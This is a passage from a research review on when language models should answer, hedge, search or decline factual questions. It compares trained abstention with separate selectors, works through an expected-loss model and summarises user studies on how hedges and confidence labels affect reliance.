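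Training a model to abstain on one kind of question can carry over to others. On AbstentionBench, the GracefulRL model, which was trained only on mathematics, scored 0.677 with cautious instructions and 0.472 with more optimistic ones, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. The score reflects both missed and needless abstentions.

But detecting that a question omits a needed telephone rate is a different skill from detecting that the model never learned a birth date. The question itself shows that the rate is missing, while a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model learned the date. AbstentionBench therefore can't replace tests of rare facts such as AA-Omniscience.

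### Trained abstention compared with a separate selector

To reduce wrong factual answers, a developer can train the model to abstain or have a separate selector decide when to abstain, as in selective prediction. Two studies from October 2026 compare these approaches.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, first made the comparison fair. A model that answers fewer questions will usually make fewer errors, so they set each selector's threshold to answer the same share of questions as the trained model. They then separated two ways in which abstention training can reduce errors. At coverage c,

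selective risk = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the original model's error rate with no abstention. A is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the selector and the trained model each answer 70. Each withholds 30 questions, of which the original model would have got 24 wrong, so D is 0.8 for both. The selector's 70 answers include 40 − 24 = 16 errors, a selective risk of 23%. If training also corrects a net five of those answers, the trained model makes 11 errors, a risk of 16%. The whole difference in risk comes from better answers, even though it makes the trained model look better at abstaining.

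Zhang and colleagues found this pattern with TruthRL, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. D averaged 84.3% for TruthRL, 84.6% for a selector based on semantic entropy, and 59.5% for a weaker selector based on token probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from corrected answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 points on average.

So they trained the models only to answer correctly and added a selector afterwards. They used the reward that treats abstention as an error. This stops the model itself from abstaining, which does no harm if another component decides which answers to withhold. The table gives average selective risk at each trained method's own coverage. The selector in the table is a classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. UCPO is a newer reinforcement-learning method with rewards that change during training.

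| Abstention training | Trained model | Original model with selector | Accuracy-trained model with selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The selector outperformed R-Tuning and UCPO even without the extra training. The comparison with TruthRL was closer. Accuracy training plus a selector had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27. That average difference comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was lower by 0.3 points.

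The stronger argument for a selector is that an operator can change its threshold at any time, whereas training fixes how readily a model abstains. Even retraining may have little effect on this. When Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, coverage changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect on CRAG, where the same change raised the abstention rate from 15% to 34%.

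A selector needs computation to produce its scores, and it may also need refitting, because training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals. Zhang and colleagues chose thresholds to match a given coverage, so their results don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would keep errors within a limit.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds chosen in advance. The researchers scored Qwen3-14B with penalties equivalent to confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. They trained a selector, a small add-on to the model, on 8,000 of the model's own TriviaQA answers to predict whether an answer was right. They compared it with the original model's P(True) score. They adjusted both scores on separate TriviaQA questions, then used them without further adjustment on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions.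 The results below combine the two thresholds. Always abstaining would score 0.

| Test | Selector | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | P(True) | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the trained selector released more answers than P(True), and a smaller share of them were wrong. Nearly all the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where P(True) released only two out of 2,000. At the 65% threshold, both released about 40% of answers, but the error rate was 16.2% with the trained selector and 23.0% with P(True).

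On NQ-Open, the trained selector ranked answers better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. But its scores were too high, and the 85% threshold had been set on different questions, so 34% of the answers it released were wrong, when no more than 15% should have been.

Some of those errors may be grading mistakes. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference after minor tidying. The researchers reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these brought the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, with a margin of error that included zero. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the selector is better or worse than refusing every question on NQ-Open.

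Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to abstain, in 12 runs of reinforcement learning. Results varied so much between runs that none of the three changes they tested had a clear benefit. Each run used only 504 questions, far too few to show that abstention training doesn't work. The reward may also have given a weak signal. If all the sampled responses to a question attempt an answer, a higher penalty lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and comparing them with their average cancels out that reduction. An earlier experiment by the same team supports penalising errors more clearly. Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 on TriviaQA after training with a penalty and −0.133 after training that rewarded only right answers.

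### Training on facts that later change

Most of this training relies on an answer key, which can't account for facts that change after grading. If a model names the transport minister correctly whenever it answers, an occasional "I don't know" scores below the average for the group of sampled responses, so training makes it rarer. After a cabinet reshuffle, the model will still give the old name, and it will be less likely to abstain than it was before this training. On AbstentionBench's questions about facts that had changed since training, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less.

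A developer could instead train the model on questions about government posts that changed hands after its knowledge cutoff, and grade the answers against current facts. The former minister's name would then count as wrong, and abstaining would earn a better reward. The classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained to detect changed facts suggests that a model's hidden states contain enough information for it to learn when to abstain. The training would also need questions about posts that had not changed hands, or the model might learn to decline every question about an office-holder.

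Contested questions have no agreed answer, so a model can't be rewarded for getting them right. AbstentionBench avoids this problem by defining abstention broadly enough to include any response that expresses uncertainty or adds caveats. If asked whether voter-ID laws lower turnout, a model would pass either by explaining why studies disagree or by replying "I don't know". Training on that measure would reward both responses equally, although only the first would help someone trying to understand the evidence.

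## Choosing between answering, searching, warning and declining

A system with a doubtful answer can give it plainly, give it with a warning, search before answering, or decline. It should pick the option with the lowest expected loss. The penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues does this for answering and declining. Adding searching and warning changes the result, because either one often has a lower expected loss than declining.

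### A price for each option

Let p be the probability that the model's closed-book answer is right. The penalties in this example are invented. A right answer given plainly has a penalty of 0, and a wrong answer that the user relies on has a penalty of 10. Declining has a penalty of 3 because the user has to look elsewhere. A warning has a penalty of 1 for the time people spend checking, and 30% of people rely on the answer anyway. A search has a penalty of 1 for delay and computing, and 10% of the answers it produces are still wrong.

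| Option | Expected cost | p = 95% | p = 75% | p = 40% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 10(1 − p) | **0.5** | 2.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Answer with a warning | 1 + 3(1 − p) | 1.15 | **1.75** | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Search | 1 + 10 × 0.1 | 2 | 2 | **2** | **2** |
| Decline | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The system should answer when p is above 86%, add a warning when p is between 67% and 86%, and search when p is lower. Declining is never the best option as long as the penalty for a search is 2. Without a search tool, the system should add a warning when p is between 33% and 86%, and decline when p is lower.

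For the capital of Australia, p is close to 1, so a search would only add to the expected loss. For the birth date in the obituary, the most likely date might have a probability of 4%. A plain answer would then have an expected loss of 9.6 and a warning 3.9, both higher than declining. If the system declines when it finds nothing, and any date it finds is right, searching is better than declining when the chance of finding the obituary is above one third.

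The transport minister example shows why p must include the risk of change. Suppose the model is 95% sure of the name it learned, and the post changes hands every two years on average. The change-rate formula of Elbadry and colleagues gives a p of about 84% three months after the cutoff. At that point, a warning that gives the date of the information is slightly better than a plain answer. After 18 months p is 45%, and the system should search. A system that used only its 95% confidence would give a plain answer both times.

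Researchers don't agree on whether voter ID laws lower turnout, so the system cannot assign a p to its conclusion. It should search for the studies and explain how their findings differ. Warning "I'm not sure" would mislead readers by suggesting that the model has forgotten something, when the evidence itself is unsettled. The system can still assign a p to single claims within the answer, such as the result of a particular study, and use it to choose between answering, searching, warning and declining.

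### How much search helps

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,104 closed-book questions and 1,884 others for which the models could use the Brave search engine. Wikipedia contains the answers to the closed-book questions, but none of five open models had answered any of them correctly. Many of the search questions take several steps to answer. One asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching that position.

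| Model | Closed-book: right / wrong* / declined | With search: right / wrong* / declined | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 / 22 / 1 | 84 / 12 / 4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 56 / 31 / 13 | 78 / 13 / 9 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31 / 56 / 14 | 73 / 10 / 17 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16 / 16 / 68 | 68 / 10 / 23 | 4.0 |

*Percentages. "Wrong" is what remains after subtracting the other two.*

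The columns use different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the gain from searching. But the models' scores are much closer together with search, which suggests that a good search tool can make up for much of what a smaller model has not stored. Scores have since risen a little. In March 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Aggregate Digest, 2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both tests, with 86% on the search questions and 79% on the closed-book ones.

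Other tests put the same questions to a model with and without search. In *HalluHard* (2026), a set of difficult conversations about subjects such as legal cases and medical guidelines, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and in more than 30% with it. OpenAI's charts show much lower rates for gpt-5-thinking on FActScore, a test of writing biographies, with 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. Search removed about half of the errors in HalluHard and nearly three-quarters in FActScore, but the error rate depended far more on the questions than on search. On real ChatGPT traffic with browsing available, OpenAI found at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of those from gpt-5-main, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

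Search can also lead a model to answer when it should decline. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With a search tool, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the average share of unanswerable questions handled correctly fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. (The paper prints 54.7% instead of 53.6%, which is the average of its nine published figures.) Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B; without it, the average fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Models declined more readily when a retrieved page stated that the question had no answer, but few pages do that.

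Xie and colleagues also measured the resources that searching uses. They count each token the model writes as 1, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500, then divide the total by the number of correct responses. Searching doubled this figure, from 382 to 765. The measure does not distinguish false answers from needless refusals, so it can show when searching is wasteful but not when an error would be dangerous.

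### Whether systems search when they need to

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models, each with its vendor's own search tool, on 400 multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions came from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, and half asked for widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and on 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the news questions (20%), although it got 38 of those right. It chose "not enough information" on 90 of the 152 news questions it didn't search for.

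The good results are partly due to the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 98% of those, but on only 77% to 82% of the other news questions. Systems may search even less often for "Who is the transport minister?", which has no time cue and has a familiar answer, unlike a question about the fall in a metal's price in New Delhi on one day. The study is preliminary. Pathirage and Srijomkwan ran each question once, the models did not all receive the same instructions, and faults in the test software made the search behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku impossible to interpret.

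Models also differ in when they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. The table shows how many prompts led to a search. For those prompts, it also gives factuality scores, on a scale up to 5, for the original responses and for new responses with search switched off.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality with search | Same prompts, search off |
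|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the most, but searching did not make its answers more factual. Some of the variation in how often models search comes from instructions that developers add to every conversation. When o4-mini was given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat.

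All four models scored higher on the prompts for which they chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models judge well when they can answer without searching. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers did not test whether searching would have improved the answers. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses a stricter test of what each model can do alone. It asks a model the same question ten times without tools, and counts a tool as necessary if any answer is wrong. By that standard, one model may need to search for an answer that another can give without searching. Even this test would misclassify the question about the minister, unless the answer key is newer than the model.

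### What people do with a warning

A warning is useful only if it changes what people do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was right. Given the models' ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' own probabilities, which the participants did not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

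Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence closely followed the wording. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. People's estimates tracked accuracy better in those cases. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they usually lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

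Warnings have more effect when people can check the answers. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for product designers, recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It bases this on an experiment in which 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the web. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were right. Some groups saw hedges on some of the answers, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

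| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Willingness to trust the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58% | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 104 | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 92 | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 94 | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by a statistically significant 9 points, but only to about the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on accuracy. An AI that is wrong half the time is also an unusually favourable case for warnings. With a more accurate AI, hedges would lead people to reject more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

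These results suggest that the 30% in the list above is too optimistic. In the first-person group, people agreed with 80% of the unhedged answers and 73% of the hedged ones. In the impersonal group, they agreed with 85% and 71%. People without the AI would have chosen the same answer 58% of the time. If only agreement above 58% counts as reliance, the hedges removed very roughly 30% of reliance in the first-person group and 50% in the impersonal group. With the values listed above, a warning can be the best option only if it stops at least half of the people who would otherwise rely on a wrong answer. If it stops fewer, the system should answer plainly or search.

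The wording of a warning strongly affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% on one introduced by "I am sure it's". "I'm pretty sure it's" would be a poor warning for an answer with a p of 75%, because about half the readers would rely on the answer anyway.

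Labels outside the text have weaker effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some versions carried a confidence label, a percentage or a list of sources. In the versions that expressed confidence, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Differences between the types of label were similarly small, and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants had no personal stake in the answer, which may have weakened the effects.

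Interviews with eight users suggest one reason for the weak response. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and one as a sign that the system had already checked it. The last interpretation makes a confidence figure harmful, because it discourages users from checking the answer themselves, which a warning is meant to make them do. A system also can't rely on users to be cautious when it gives no warning. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

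### Whether people would use a cautious system

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini because it declined to answer much more often. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* quotes a commenter on similar results, who pointed out that more than half of the responses would be "I don't know" and added, "Nobody would use something that did that".

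The commenter has a point about closed-book answers to hard questions, but a deployed system can also search. On FACTS, GPT-5 mini declined 68% of the closed-book questions but only 23% of the search questions. That is still high compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which declined 4% of the search questions and answered 84% correctly. For every 100 search questions, GPT-5 mini declined 18 more than Gemini 3 Pro and gave about two fewer wrong answers, so its caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about eight times as bad as a refusal.

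That ratio varies with the topic of the question, and a system can adjust its caution to match. The next table keeps the earlier losses for searching, warning and declining, and changes only the harm from a wrong answer. Each cell gives the values of p for which that option has the lowest expected loss.

| Harm from a wrong answer | Answer plainly | Warn | Search | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
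| 2, as for film trivia | Above 40% | Never | Below 40% | Never |
| 10 | Above 86% | 67% to 86% | Below 67% | Never |
| 100, as for a drug dose | Above 98.6% | 93.3% to 98.6% | Never | Below 93.3% |

Searching is never the best choice in the last row because a 10% error rate is too high for a drug dose. If the system searched official prescribing guidance and only 1% of its answers were wrong, the loss from searching would be 2, which is less than the 3 for declining, so the system would never need to decline. The loss from declining may also be greater than 3 when someone needs the dose urgently.

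Users seem to want this kind of variation. In a survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, 59% about everyday matters and 42% about games and role-play. It is less certain what users would tolerate. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges lowered willingness to trust the AI by a third of a point, while impersonal ones did not. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.4 points, and high-confidence labels made the loss larger. Errors therefore seem to reduce trust more than hedges do, but both experiments measured attitudes after a single session, not whether anyone stopped using the product.

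### Assistants in use and questions about public services

Assistants give users links more often than estimates of confidence. Warren and colleagues describe citations as a common feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Checking links takes effort, and participants in the medical experiment opened one for only about a third of the AI's answers. Most replies don't involve a search. In conversations that 613 users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT searched in 6% of its turns and Claude in 3%. Both rates were rising, however, and users often don't ask for facts.

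The controls that developers offer do not necessarily change how cautious a model is. In August 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers received a slider that sets how much effort the model puts into a response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). More effort does not make a model more willing to decline. When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a point, its handling of unanswerable ones got 1.2 points worse, and the cost of each correct response nearly tripled.

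Government services are a good test of these choices because errors can cost people money and an authoritative source exists. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o on more than 22,000 artificial questions like those citizens ask. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), software splits each response into single facts, checks them against the government website gov.uk, and separately records whether the model declined to answer.

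The models were generally accurate, but the quality of their answers varied widely, and they did not reliably indicate when they lacked the information to answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could cause a parent needless legal expense. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

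Some models also buried the answer in unrelated detail. Asking for shorter answers made them less accurate, so a public service can't fix this by telling the model to be brief. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident in an answer, so long answers are risky too. The Open Data Institute recommends keeping answers close to gov.uk, which amounts to searching one trusted source by default. For these questions, that probably takes less work than estimating p each time.

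In one of the examples, the system needed to ask the user a question before it could choose between answering, searching, warning and declining. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard deadline for a Self Assessment tax return without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines both the return it must file and the deadline. Searching would not have been enough without that information.
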